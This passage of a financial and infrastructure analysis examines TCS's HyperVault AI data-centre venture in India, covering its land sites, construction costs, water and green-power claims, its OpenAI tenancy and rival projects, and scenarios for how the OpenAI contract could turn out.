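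Krithivasan said the collaboration "lays the foundation" for the first Helios infrastructure in India. The announcement names no customer for it.

### Room for TCS's own cloud

The most likely way for TCS to own computers in a HyperVault building is through SovereignSecure Cloud, a service it launched for Indian clients in 2025. A sovereign cloud keeps customers' data, and usually control of the computers, within one country. TCS was still working to expand this market in October 2026, when it announced a partnership on sovereign cloud adoption with ManageEngine, a division of the Indian software company Zoho.

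TCS could rent space from HyperVault like any other tenant and install its own servers there. This would be most useful where an anchor customer leaves part of a building empty. For example, if OpenAI took 100 MW of a 120 MW building, 20 MW would be left over. If TCS took the rest, HyperVault would collect full rent on the building and would not have to look for smaller tenants.

But the rent would come from TCS, HyperVault's majority owner, so it would cancel out in TCS's consolidated accounts, while TPG would keep a claim on its share of HyperVault's profit. TCS would gain only if its cloud customers paid enough to cover the space and the servers.

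Ordinary cloud work is also a poor match for these buildings. A bank's databases or a ministry's email can run in racks of 10 to 12 kW, which don't need expensive liquid cooling. AI services for the same customers would suit the buildings better, but someone would have to buy the chips. At Stargate's average, the computers for 10 MW would cost about $430 million to $450 million, slightly more than TCS spent on property and equipment worldwide in FY26. TCS can afford that, but even a small AI cloud of its own would change how much capital the company needs.

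### Land in three states

In November 2025 TCS officials named Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad and Chennai as intended locations and hoped to build the capacity within five years, according to Telangana Today, but the list of locations soon changed.

The Navi Mumbai site came first. Storyboard18's *TCS eyes AWS, OpenAI tie-ups for 120 MW Navi Mumbai data centre* (January 2026), citing the news site Moneycontrol, reported that TCS was talking to OpenAI and Amazon's AWS about becoming anchor customers there.

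In July TCS reportedly received 200 acres in Anakapalli district, near the port of Visakhapatnam, from the government of Andhra Pradesh. w.media's *TCS adds Anakapalli and Pune sites to fuel its data center push* (2026) cites an Economic Times report that this would be OpenAI's first site in India, but says neither company had confirmed what the land was for. A data centre is the most likely use, because the state's cabinet had approved a TCS data centre in Visakhapatnam on 10 October 2025, the day after TCS announced its plan, according to Yo Vizag's *State Cabinet okays establishment of data centres in Vizag*. Google is building a 1 GW data centre in the same district, so both projects would need power and construction workers at the same time.

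The third site is 88 acres at Bopkhel, on the northern edge of Pune. The seller is Hemisphere Properties, a state-owned company that disposes of land left over from VSNL, the telecom company that became Tata Communications. w.media reports that HyperVault paid Rs 640.50 crore. Kapoor's *Hemisphere Properties Sells Pune Land for ₹640.50 Crore to Data Center Firm* describes an agreement that still needed shareholder approval because the sale counted as a large transaction between related parties. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same sale.

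The price is more than the Rs 407 crore that TCS and TPG had paid into HyperVault by March. To complete the purchase, HyperVault would need more money from its owners or a loan.

| Site | Land | Capacity | Tenant in press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navi Mumbai | Not stated | About 120 MW | OpenAI and AWS, in talks in January |
| Anakapalli | 200 acres | Not stated | OpenAI, unconfirmed |
| Bopkhel, Pune | 88 acres | Not stated | None |
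| Hyderabad | 264 acres | Up to 1 GW | None |

OpenAI's 100 MW could go to any of these sites. Navi Mumbai is the best fit in size and probably the quickest to build. The more recent press report supports Anakapalli, but *Tata Acquires Land in India for Planned OpenAI Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2026) notes that reports of the land deals did not confirm OpenAI as the user of either new site. OpenAI may not have chosen yet, or the contract may leave the choice to HyperVault.

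### 264 acres near Hyderabad

On 5 September 2026 TCS announced that HyperVault had secured 264 acres in Hyderabad, the capital of the southern state of Telangana, for a campus of up to 1 GW. The land is in Bharat Future City, a new urban area that the state is planning outside Hyderabad, according to The News Minute's *This decade is one of AI*. The campus will be built in phases as customers and technology require. HyperVault "and its partners" expect to invest up to Rs 70,000 crore to build and manage the campus.

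HyperVault also signed a memorandum of understanding with the state, according to Times of Oman's *TCS-HyperVault signs MoU with Telangana for Rs 70,000 crore AI data centre* (2026). Indian states sign many such memoranda with investors, usually to record intentions rather than binding duties. The land is stronger evidence that the project is serious, although "secured" could mean a purchase, a lease or an allotment by the state.

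D. Sridhar Babu, the state's industries minister, traced the agreement to a conversation in Davos in January 2026 between Telangana's chief minister, Revanth Reddy, and Chandrasekaran of Tata Sons. TCS was already considering Hyderabad in October 2025, so the meeting probably advanced an existing idea. Babu also said Telangana had competed with five other states, according to The Pioneer's *Tata group to build 1GW AI data centre campus in Hyderabad* (2026). That competition put TCS in a good position to ask for concessions. Krithivasan thanked the state for its "investment-friendly policies", but the announcement does not specify any incentives, the land price or the power supplier.

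The price of the land probably matters less than the power terms. At the Pune site's price of about Rs 7.3 crore an acre, the Hyderabad land would cost about Rs 1,900 crore, less than 3% of the planned investment. A full campus would use about 11 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a discount of half a rupee per kilowatt-hour would save about Rs 550 crore a year, which would add up to more than the price of the land within four years.

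The national government also offers incentives. According to DW, it has given data centres infrastructure status, which generally makes long-term loans easier to get. It has also announced a two-decade tax break for foreign technology companies that serve overseas customers from Indian data centres. Services to Indian clients don't qualify, so OpenAI would get little from the tax break if it used its capacity for Indian users, as it said it would. But the break gives AI companies a reason to serve other countries from India. Krithivasan said Hyderabad would serve "global customers", which fits this incentive.

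Indian rules normally require environmental clearance for building projects of more than 20,000 square metres, and a gigawatt campus would be far larger. The announcement doesn't list the approvals HyperVault has. Big cloud companies are unlikely to sign firm contracts until it has every approval it needs.

### A higher price, partly because of the rupee

The ceiling of Rs 70,000 crore is well above the $6.5 billion cost that TCS gave a year earlier. Telangana Today converted that cost to about Rs 57,600 crore in November 2025, so the new figure is 22% higher in rupees. *India's TCS unit to invest up to $7.4 billion* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, puts the new ceiling at $7.4 billion. That is only 14% higher in dollars, because the rupee had weakened from about 89 to 95 to the dollar. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Hub Powers 1GW Campus in Hyderabad*, gives $8.2 billion,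 which implies an outdated exchange rate of about 85 rupees to the dollar.

The new figure is a ceiling, so it should be compared with the top of Seksaria's October 2025 range, which was $7 billion, or about Rs 62,000 crore at the time. It is 6% higher in dollars and 13% higher in rupees. The rupee comparison is fairer for land, labour and cement, which HyperVault buys in India, and the dollar comparison for imported equipment.

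The new figure may also cover more, because TCS's announcement includes managing the campus as well as building it, and "partners" could include power companies that build wind or solar farms for the site. As of November 2025, TPG was to be HyperVault's only equity partner, so the plural "partners" suggests lenders, suppliers or new investors.

The $7.4 billion almost certainly excludes the chips, because it is only 15% of Stargate's average cost per gigawatt with computers included. In this respect, Hyderabad follows the passive model of 2025.

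If HyperVault spent the whole amount on construction, the cost would be Rs 70 crore per MW, compared with Nanda's estimate of Rs 45 crore. It would then need yearly income of about Rs 12 crore per MW, instead of Rs 7.7 crore, to earn an IRR of 15%. Tenants might not pay that much rent when other Indian operators can build for less. The real construction cost is probably below Rs 70 crore per MW, but TCS has not published a breakdown.

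### The same gigawatt or a second one?

Hyderabad alone could now reach TCS's original target of 1 GW, which would leave none of that target to be met by Navi Mumbai, Pune or Anakapalli. The September announcement describes HyperVault as building towards "in excess of one gigawatt" but gives no exact figure.

The land gives a rough idea of how much capacity TCS could build. A gigawatt on 264 acres is 3.8 MW per acre. At that density, Anakapalli could hold about 760 MW and Pune about 330 MW, which would bring the three sites to about 2.1 GW. Navi Mumbai would add to that.

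TCS has not raised its spending commitment to match, and the announcement mentions no new equity from TCS or TPG. TCS probably now has more land than its original target requires and will build wherever customers want to be. It has not promised 2 GW, so Hyderabad shouldn't be added to the earlier gigawatt.

Holding spare land is fairly cheap. At the Pune price and the Hyderabad density, land costs about Rs 1.9 crore per MW, or 4% of Nanda's construction cost. Spare land also lets HyperVault offer a tenant a choice of cities and room to expand, which OpenAI might want if it takes more than 100 MW. The risk is that states often expect a company to build by a deadline in return for land, and TCS has not said whether it accepted one.

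### When the first building could open

Hart gives 2 June 2028 as the target for inaugurating the Hyderabad campus, but TCS's announcement includes no opening date. Telangana was created on 2 June 2014, so the date looks more like a political target than an engineer's estimate. It could only apply to a first phase, because HyperVault plans to add the rest as demand appears.

HyperVault could meet the date under Nanda's estimate of 18 months for construction, but it would have to start building by the beginning of December 2026, only three months after the announcement. It would also need the permits and the grid connection by then.

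Only the Navi Mumbai site could open in the first half of 2027, because its 18-month schedule runs from late 2025. For Hyderabad, 18 months from the day of the announcement would run until March 2028.

If the Hyderabad site opens in June 2028, it will be too late to bring in the FY28 revenue Seksaria had hoped for, so HyperVault will need another site to open earlier.

There is little evidence of building work. Storyboard18 described Navi Mumbai as under development in January 2026, which could mean anything from design work to foundations. The September announcement describes Hyderabad entirely in the future tense and reports no construction at the other sites. Until TCS reports a construction start, the land purchases are better evidence of progress than the opening dates.

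### What "water-neutral" would require

TCS says the campus will use "water-neutral design principles". The term has no single legal definition, but companies usually use it to mean that they cut their water use and then return as much water to the area as they still consume, for example by restoring lakes or treating wastewater.

Direct-to-chip cooling uses little water by itself, because the coolant circulates in a closed loop. But the heat still has to leave the building, and the operator has two main ways of removing it:

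- Cooling towers let some water evaporate, which carries heat away cheaply even in hot weather.
- Dry coolers blow outside air over closed pipes. They use almost no water, but they need more electricity and work less well on hot days.

Evaporative cooling uses about 1.5 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour of heat it removes. If cooling towers removed all the heat from 100 MW of computers at full load, about 1.3 billion litres would evaporate each year. For 1 GW, it would be 13 billion litres a year, or 36 million litres a day. That is enough for about 260,000 people at the usual Indian planning standard of 135 litres per person per day.

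Rainwater from the site could supply less than a tenth of the replacement water that a full campus with cooling towers would need. Hyderabad gets about 800 mm of rain a year, so HyperVault would collect under 0.9 billion litres even if it caught all the rain that fell on its 264 acres. Treated sewage could supply the towers without using drinking water, if the city has enough of it nearby.

With dry coolers, HyperVault could come close to neutrality without replacing much water. This is more practical with direct-to-chip cooling than with older systems, because many chips can run on fairly warm coolant, which releases its heat even into hot air. But the fans, and any chillers needed on the hottest days, would make it harder to reach Nanda's PUE target. TCS has not said which method it will use, so its promise can't be assessed yet.

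Stan (2026), in *TCS commits $7.4B to a one-gigawatt AI campus in Hyderabad*, compares the promise with European rules. Every year, operators in the European Union must report to a European database how much water, and how much drinking water, each data centre above 500 kW uses. Stan writes that nobody in India has to prove such a claim.

That is a little too strong. India's market regulator requires the 1,000 largest listed companies, including TCS, to publish their yearly water use and to show how much of their energy comes from renewable and other sources. Projects with environmental clearance must also report regularly on whether they meet its conditions. But a total for all of TCS would not show what one campus uses, and a company may leave its subsidiaries out of its report. Stan's main point, that the public may have no simple way to check the claim, is still good.

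The question matters because the region is dry. *India’s TCS gets TPG to fund half of $2B AI data center* says that dense, liquid-cooled data centres raise concerns about resources in a country already short of water. The September announcement quotes two politicians and two executives but no residents, so it doesn't show what people near the site think.

### What green power would require

TCS also says the campus will use green energy, but doesn't say how much or by when. Even if it met Nanda's PUE target, a full campus would draw 1.25 to 1.3 GW day and night. Solar panels in a good Indian location produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so HyperVault would need roughly 5 GW of them to match its annual electricity use. At four acres per megawatt, they would cover about 20,000 acres, more than 70 times the area of the campus. Wind farms would reduce that area, but nearly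 all the power would still have to come from outside the campus through the grid.

Matching yearly electricity use with renewable power is also easier than running on renewable power every hour. Under yearly matching, the campus would sell or share surplus solar power at midday and draw on India's mostly coal-fired grid at night. For an hourly match, HyperVault would need very large batteries, hydroelectric storage or a supplier that had them, and the electricity would cost more.

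Nanda's claim that renewables would be cheaper than grid power is most plausible for a mix that still relies on the grid at night. A tenant with strict climate targets might want a larger share of renewables, and would probably have to pay more for it. A first phase of 100 MW would need about 500 MW of solar panels, much less than the full site. A signed supply contract of that size would be the first real evidence for the green power claim.

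## Demand, rivals and OpenAI's finances up to December 2026

By December 2026 HyperVault had land for more than the gigawatt it originally planned, but only one named tenant, OpenAI, which had agreed to take 100 MW. OpenAI's losses were larger than its revenue, and several much bigger Indian groups were planning their own data centres. TCS's shares had fallen by more than a third, though the data centres had little to do with that.

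### Can OpenAI pay the rent?

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, or a little over $4 billion a month, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The company says it is growing rapidly. A $70 billion figure had circulated in September, but Axios reported in October that it counted sales through partners in full. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI lost customers.

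In the third quarter OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue.

Cancelling the HyperVault lease would save OpenAI very little relative to its losses. OpenAI lost about $118 million a day in that quarter, while HyperVault needs roughly $87 million to $99 million a year in rent from the 100 MW. Even with electricity included, a year of that capacity would cost OpenAI less than it lost in two days.

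The computers would cost more than $4 billion for 100 MW and more than $40 billion for 1 GW, which is most of a year's revenue. Whether OpenAI buys them or rents them from another company, somebody has to lend or invest that money based on OpenAI's prospects. OpenAI's losses therefore threaten the expansion to 1 GW much more than the first phase, though the first phase also remains at some risk until someone orders the chips.

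A bank has to look further ahead, to whether OpenAI can pay rent in 2035. OpenAI depends on investors to cover its losses, so it will need either their continued funding or profits that it doesn't yet make. TCS has not disclosed whether another company guarantees the rent.

### What happened at other Stargate sites

OpenAI's data centre projects outside the United States have had mixed results. It announced Stargate UK in September 2025 with the chipmaker Nvidia and the British data centre company Nscale, then paused it in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation. In Norway, where OpenAI had announced a 230 MW site near Narvik, Microsoft reportedly took capacity that OpenAI had been expected to use. OpenAI also added sites, including the one in India in February 2026. Its largest foreign project, in Abu Dhabi, resembles TCS's plan. The Abu Dhabi project has a first phase of 200 MW and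 a target of 1 GW.

OpenAI's pause in Britain shows that it will stop a project it has announced with a government's support if the costs look wrong. Its promise in India, "potential to scale to 1 gigawatt", is weaker than the one it made in Britain. The pause is only a partial warning for India, though, because British businesses pay some of the highest electricity prices in the developed world, while Nanda expected cheap renewable power to be one of HyperVault's advantages.

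The Norwegian site is a more encouraging example for a landlord. When OpenAI stepped back, a hyperscaler had a use for the site, so the space did not have to stay empty. HyperVault would have the same protection only if it built where hyperscalers want capacity and did not design the building too specifically for one tenant.

### The Indian competition

HyperVault's rivals include companies with cheaper access to land and power, and some of them will use the space themselves.

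| Project | Capacity | Customer | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperVault | 1 GW target | OpenAI for 100 MW | Land secured; no construction start announced |
| Google, with Adani's data centre venture and Airtel, Visakhapatnam | 1 GW | Google itself | In development |
| Adani's data centre venture, all sites | 5 GW target, including work for Google | Google and others | Some sites open; group's investment plan runs to 2035 |
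| Reliance, Jamnagar | About 3 GW planned | Reliance's own AI services and partners | First 120 MW promised for late 2026 |
| Digital Connexion (Reliance, Brookfield and Digital Realty), Visakhapatnam | 1 GW | None named at announcement | Announced in November 2025, due by 2030 |
| Nxtra, Airtel's data centre company | 1 GW target | Cloud companies and Indian businesses | Already runs data centres across India |
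| HCLTech, Bhubaneswar | Up to 50 MW | Sarvam is a partner | Site chosen in July 2026 |

Google's project hurts HyperVault by adding capacity and by reducing the need to rent for one of its few possible anchor customers. Google may still rent elsewhere in India, as hyperscalers often do.

Reliance and Adani also generate power on a large scale. TCS has to buy power from others, including its sister company Tata Power, on terms that both companies' shareholders can accept. HyperVault's advantage is TCS's services business, which matters to an AI company that wants Indian corporate customers but much less to a hyperscaler that already has them.

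### The tax break of 2026

A tax break in India's February 2026 budget improved the prospects of all these projects. Until 2047, it covers what a foreign cloud company earns from customers abroad by using an Indian data centre. Previously, such a company might have worried that its machines in India gave it a taxable business there. The company must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which pays tax in the normal way.

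The budget also helps foreign groups that own Indian data centres through a subsidiary. If the subsidiary charges its foreign parent its costs plus 15%, the tax authorities will accept the price. HyperVault's tenants are not its parent companies, so this rule does not help HyperVault, which pays ordinary company tax on its profit.

The finance bill, as the government introduced it, included a condition that could matter for the passive model: the foreign company must not own or operate the data centre's physical infrastructure. A tenant that rents a finished building from HyperVault doesn't own the building, but it does own the servers. If the authorities count servers as infrastructure, the tenant might need an Indian company to own them and rent them out. TCS could do this, but it would then be taking on the active layer, which it has so far avoided.

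The tax break could bring more training work to India, but tenants of rival landlords can claim it too.

### Is there still room?

Adani, Reliance, Digital Connexion and Nxtra alone are targeting a combined 10 GW, counting Google's gigawatt as part of Adani's. With HyperVault's 1 GW and the 1.9 GW that India already had in FY26, the total is almost 13 GW, above Sathe's forecast of 10 to 12 GW.

Large Indian projects are rarely all built on time, so the next table shows how much capacity the rivals could complete before too little demand was left for HyperVault. It subtracts existing capacity and HyperVault's 1 GW from each demand forecast and compares the remainder with the rivals' 10 GW.

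| Demand forecast | Left for the rivals | Share of their targets they could build |
|---|---|---|
| 12 GW (Sathe, upper end) | 9.1 GW | 91% |
| 10 GW (Sathe, lower end) | 7.1 GW | 71% |
| 7 GW (HCLTech, upper end) | 4.1 GW | 41% |
| 5 GW (HCLTech, lower end) | 2.1 GW | 21% |
| 3 GW (Tata Communications' chief executive) | 0.1 GW | 1% |

The calculation is rough because it leaves out smaller builders, counts some existing Adani and Nxtra capacity twice, and does not adjust for the different dates of the forecasts and targets. Still, Sathe's forecast leaves room for HyperVault even if its rivals complete most of their plans, while HCLTech's leaves room only if they complete less than half.

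The first 100 MW hardly depends on any of this because it has a tenant, but the forecasts matter for the other 900 MW. HyperVault has also lost some time, since companies that open data centres in 2026 and 2027 can sign tenants while it is still preparing its sites.

### The search for a second customer

In October 2025 TCS had hoped for several anchor customers. A year later OpenAI was still the only one it had named.

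On the April 2026 call, TCS gave HyperVault its own part of the presentation. Subramanian listed the companies that would help build and equip the sites, including Tata Power, Tata Projects, GE, Honeywell, ABB and Siemens. In July, HyperVault got only a brief mention in Krithivasan's opening remarks.

TCS does not seem to have announced a second HyperVault tenant with its October results. *TCS Q2 profit rises 8% YoY, AI revenue crosses $3 billion* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) covered the quarter's orders, margins, regions and AI revenue without mentioning HyperVault. Krithivasan highlighted new services deals with the carmaker Porsche and the American retailer Best Buy.

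The talks have not necessarily failed. A contract for 100 to 200 MW commits a tenant to several billion dollars of computers, and tenants usually ask for confidentiality until late in the process. But TCS said in April that it was discussing commercial terms, and if demand were as urgent as management said, eight months was long enough for at least one of those talks to lead to an announcement.

The two large services deals that Krithivasan credited in July to HyperVault's partnerships may have come from suppliers rather than prospective tenants. Subramanian said in April that many of TCS's existing customers also supplied HyperVault. In July TCS announced a new contract with ABB, which sells electrical equipment and had signed a cooperation agreement covering data centres earlier in the year. TCS did not say that this was one of the two deals. If suppliers did give TCS work because HyperVault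 buys from them, the data centres could help TCS's services business even without a second tenant, though TCS might lose some of the benefit by paying higher equipment prices.

### TCS's results for July to September 2026

TCS's services business was growing again, but slowly. Revenue for the September quarter was Rs 73,188 crore, up 11.2% from a year earlier. Most of the increase came from the weaker rupee, since at constant exchange rates revenue grew by 1.5% in North America, 3.3% in continental Europe and 4.5% in the United Kingdom, according to Dhruvaraj. Revenue rose by 0.5% from the previous quarter, also at constant exchange rates.

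News reports gave very different growth figures for TCS's second-quarter net profit of Rs 13,884 crore. Business Standard's *TCS Q2 review* (2026) reported a 14.9% rise from the Rs 12,075 crore reported a year earlier, while Dhruvaraj used a year-earlier figure of Rs 12,904 crore and found a rise of 7.6%. The two year-earlier figures differ by roughly the after-tax severance costs of 2025, so the smaller rise is a better measure of how the business performed. IANS reported a 4% rise over the June quarter, but TCS had booked a legal charge of Rs 668 crore in that quarter. Excluding that charge, profit was almost flat.

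The operating margin was 24%, against 25.2% a year earlier. Seksaria said on the TCS call in July that annual pay rises had taken 1.7 percentage points off the margin in the June quarter, and he wanted to return to at least 25% by the end of the year. In April he had named "new businesses" among several reasons for higher overheads. HyperVault is presumably one of these businesses, but it has no open buildings, so it can't account for much of the fall in margin.

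TCS's AI services were growing much faster than the rest of its business. Their annualised revenue rose from $2.6 billion in June to $3.1 billion in September, an increase of about $125 million in quarterly revenue. TCS's total quarterly revenue grew by only about $40 million at constant exchange rates, so revenue from everything else must have fallen by roughly $85 million, or a little over 1%. However, TCS may have counted some older work as AI once it began using AI tools for it.

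Krithivasan expected something like this, telling analysts in April that traditional revenue would slowly decline while AI revenue more than made up for it. In July he added that many AI projects last only one or two quarters, so TCS has to keep winning new ones. This strengthens the original argument for data centres, because long leases are more useful to TCS when its services income is less predictable. However, the OpenAI lease is too small to help much.

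### Why the shares fell

TCS's shares closed at Rs 2,075.25 on 8 October 2026, just before the results. They had fallen 35.7% since the start of the year and were close to their 52-week low of Rs 1,976, according to IANS. They had also lost more than a fifth of their value since the day of the OpenAI announcement.

TCS shares recovered a little the next morning. Business Today's *TCS shares rally 5%; top 5 IT stocks add Rs 56,000 cr* (2026) put the price at Rs 2,173.55, up 4.7%, despite news of a suspension of H-1B visas, which Indian IT companies use to send staff to the United States. The gain added about Rs 32,000 crore to TCS's market value, more than three times the total TCS has promised HyperVault.

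TCS's market value had fallen by about Rs 415,000 crore since January. Even if investors assumed that TCS would pay the full Rs 70,000 crore for the Hyderabad campus alone and earn nothing from it, that would explain only a sixth of the fall.

Other IT companies' shares are better evidence. Infosys, which had announced no AI data centres, fell from about Rs 1,600 a share at the start of 2026 to Rs 1,016.80 on 9 October, a slightly larger fall than TCS's. Business Today reported in *TCS, Infosys, HCL Tech, Wipro, TechM* (2026) that shares across Indian IT had been "hammered hard". The fall in TCS's shares is therefore much more likely to have a cause that affected companies with and without data centres than one that affected only TCS.

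No analyst asked about HyperVault on the April and July calls, but at least six asked how far AI would reduce TCS's revenue or the number of staff it needs. One of them, Abhishek Shindadkar of InCred Capital, cited predictions that $1 trillion of spending on IT services could shrink by almost $300 billion within a few years. Krithivasan said he saw no sign of this and repeated that clients who received savings often gave TCS more work.

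Vibhor Singhal of Nuvama said in April that TCS's growth in FY26 had trailed its closest competitor's by five to six percentage points, probably the widest gap ever. The loss of the BSNL contract in India was part of the reason. TCS was still behind in the September quarter, when HCLTech grew 2.3% over the previous quarter and Infosys 1.2%, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). Wipro didn't grow. Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026) described weak growth across the industry and quoted doubts about a broader recovery.

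Some analysts did count the data centres against TCS. The clearest criticism with a figure attached came from Jefferies, which wrote in October 2025 that they would add limited upside and had limited synergies with the services business, according to Upstox. Jefferies cut its earnings estimates by up to 1%, though it was also worried about slow growth and a shrinking workforce.

By October 2026 brokers were moderately cautious about TCS. Morgan Stanley, which had rated the shares favourably a year earlier, was now neutral, with a target of Rs 2,160. CLSA suggested holding them, with a target of Rs 2,038, according to Business Today's *TCS share price targets* (2026). Nomura, one of the first critics of the data centre plan, still recommended buying the shares on 30 October after meeting management. Business Today's *TCS share price target* (2026) led its report of that meeting with AI services,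 which had reached about 10% of revenue and had grown by 15% to 20% a quarter over the past year.

### Three ways the OpenAI contract could go

HyperVault's future depends heavily on whether OpenAI expands to the full gigawatt, keeps its 100 MW, or leaves before its contract ends. To be cautious, the cases below use the higher of management's two cost estimates, $1 billion per 150 MW (about Rs 59 crore per MW), which Kotak Neo's *TCS Bets Big on AI Infrastructure* also reports.

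The table assumes that 15-year loans at 9% pay for 70% of the cost, that TCS supplies 51% of the rest, and that OpenAI pays enough for a 15% IRR. Amounts are in crore rupees.

| | OpenAI takes 1 GW | OpenAI stays at 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the buildings | 59,000 | 5,900 |
| Loans | 41,300 | 4,130 |
| TCS's own money | 9,000 | 900 |
| Yearly income after running costs | 10,100 | 1,010 |
| Yearly loan payments | 5,120 | 510 |
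| Income as a share of TCS's revenue | 3.5% | 0.35% |

**If OpenAI grows to 1 GW**, TCS would reach its target without finding another tenant. Its half of the cash left after loan payments would be about Rs 2,500 crore a year, or 17 days of its current profit. By building in phases, TCS could wait to spend more until OpenAI had signed for the next phase and started paying for earlier ones.

That protection weakens if TCS builds faster. To finish within five to seven years, it would probably need to build two 200 MW phases at once, with Rs 23,600 crore tied up in buildings that don't yet earn revenue. If the plan succeeds, HyperVault will also depend more on OpenAI each year. By the end, Rs 41,300 crore of loans (about $4.3 billion at the September 2026 exchange rate) would depend on that one customer. TCS had $5.3 billion in invested funds in June, so it could cover a guarantee of that size,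 but doing so would use up most of its spare cash.

**If OpenAI stays at 100 MW**, TCS would have a sound but very small business. Building in phases works best in this scenario, provided the first building is no larger than the contract, because TCS would not build the other 900 MW.

HyperVault would still hold the land. If the Hyderabad site cost as much per acre as the one in Pune, the two would together cost about Rs 2,500 crore, far more than the first phase needs from TCS and TPG combined. Interest at 9% on the unused part would exceed Rs 200 crore a year, compared with the Rs 500 crore that the OpenAI building would leave for its owners. HyperVault could sell the land or wait for other tenants, but a state that provided land for a data centre may not allow a sale.

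**If OpenAI leaves early**, the loss depends mainly on when. The next table, again in crore rupees, covers a 100 MW building for which TCS finds no other tenant.

| OpenAI leaves | Cash received by TCS and TPG, out of 1,770 invested | Loan still owed |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the building opens | 0 | 4,130 |
| After three years | 1,490 | 3,670 |
| After six years | 2,980 | 3,070 |

Without a guarantee, TCS could lose at most its Rs 900 crore, about six days of profit. After three years it would be about Rs 140 crore short of recovering its money, and after six it would have made a profit even if the lenders took the building. The lenders would bear most of the loss, so they have good reason to demand a guarantee from TCS, a large exit fee from OpenAI, or faster repayment. With a full guarantee, TCS's possible loss at the opening would rise to about Rs 5,000 crore, before any money from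 selling or re-letting the building.

HyperVault could cover its loan payments with about half of the original income, so it could charge a replacement tenant much lower rent. Building in phases would stop the loss from spreading to sites where work hasn't begun, but it wouldn't protect a phase that TCS has already finished.

OpenAI would be most likely to leave during a general slump in AI, when other AI companies would also be cutting back and Reliance, Adani and other rivals would be discounting their own empty space. Ordinary businesses could use the building, but they wouldn't pay extra for its liquid cooling.
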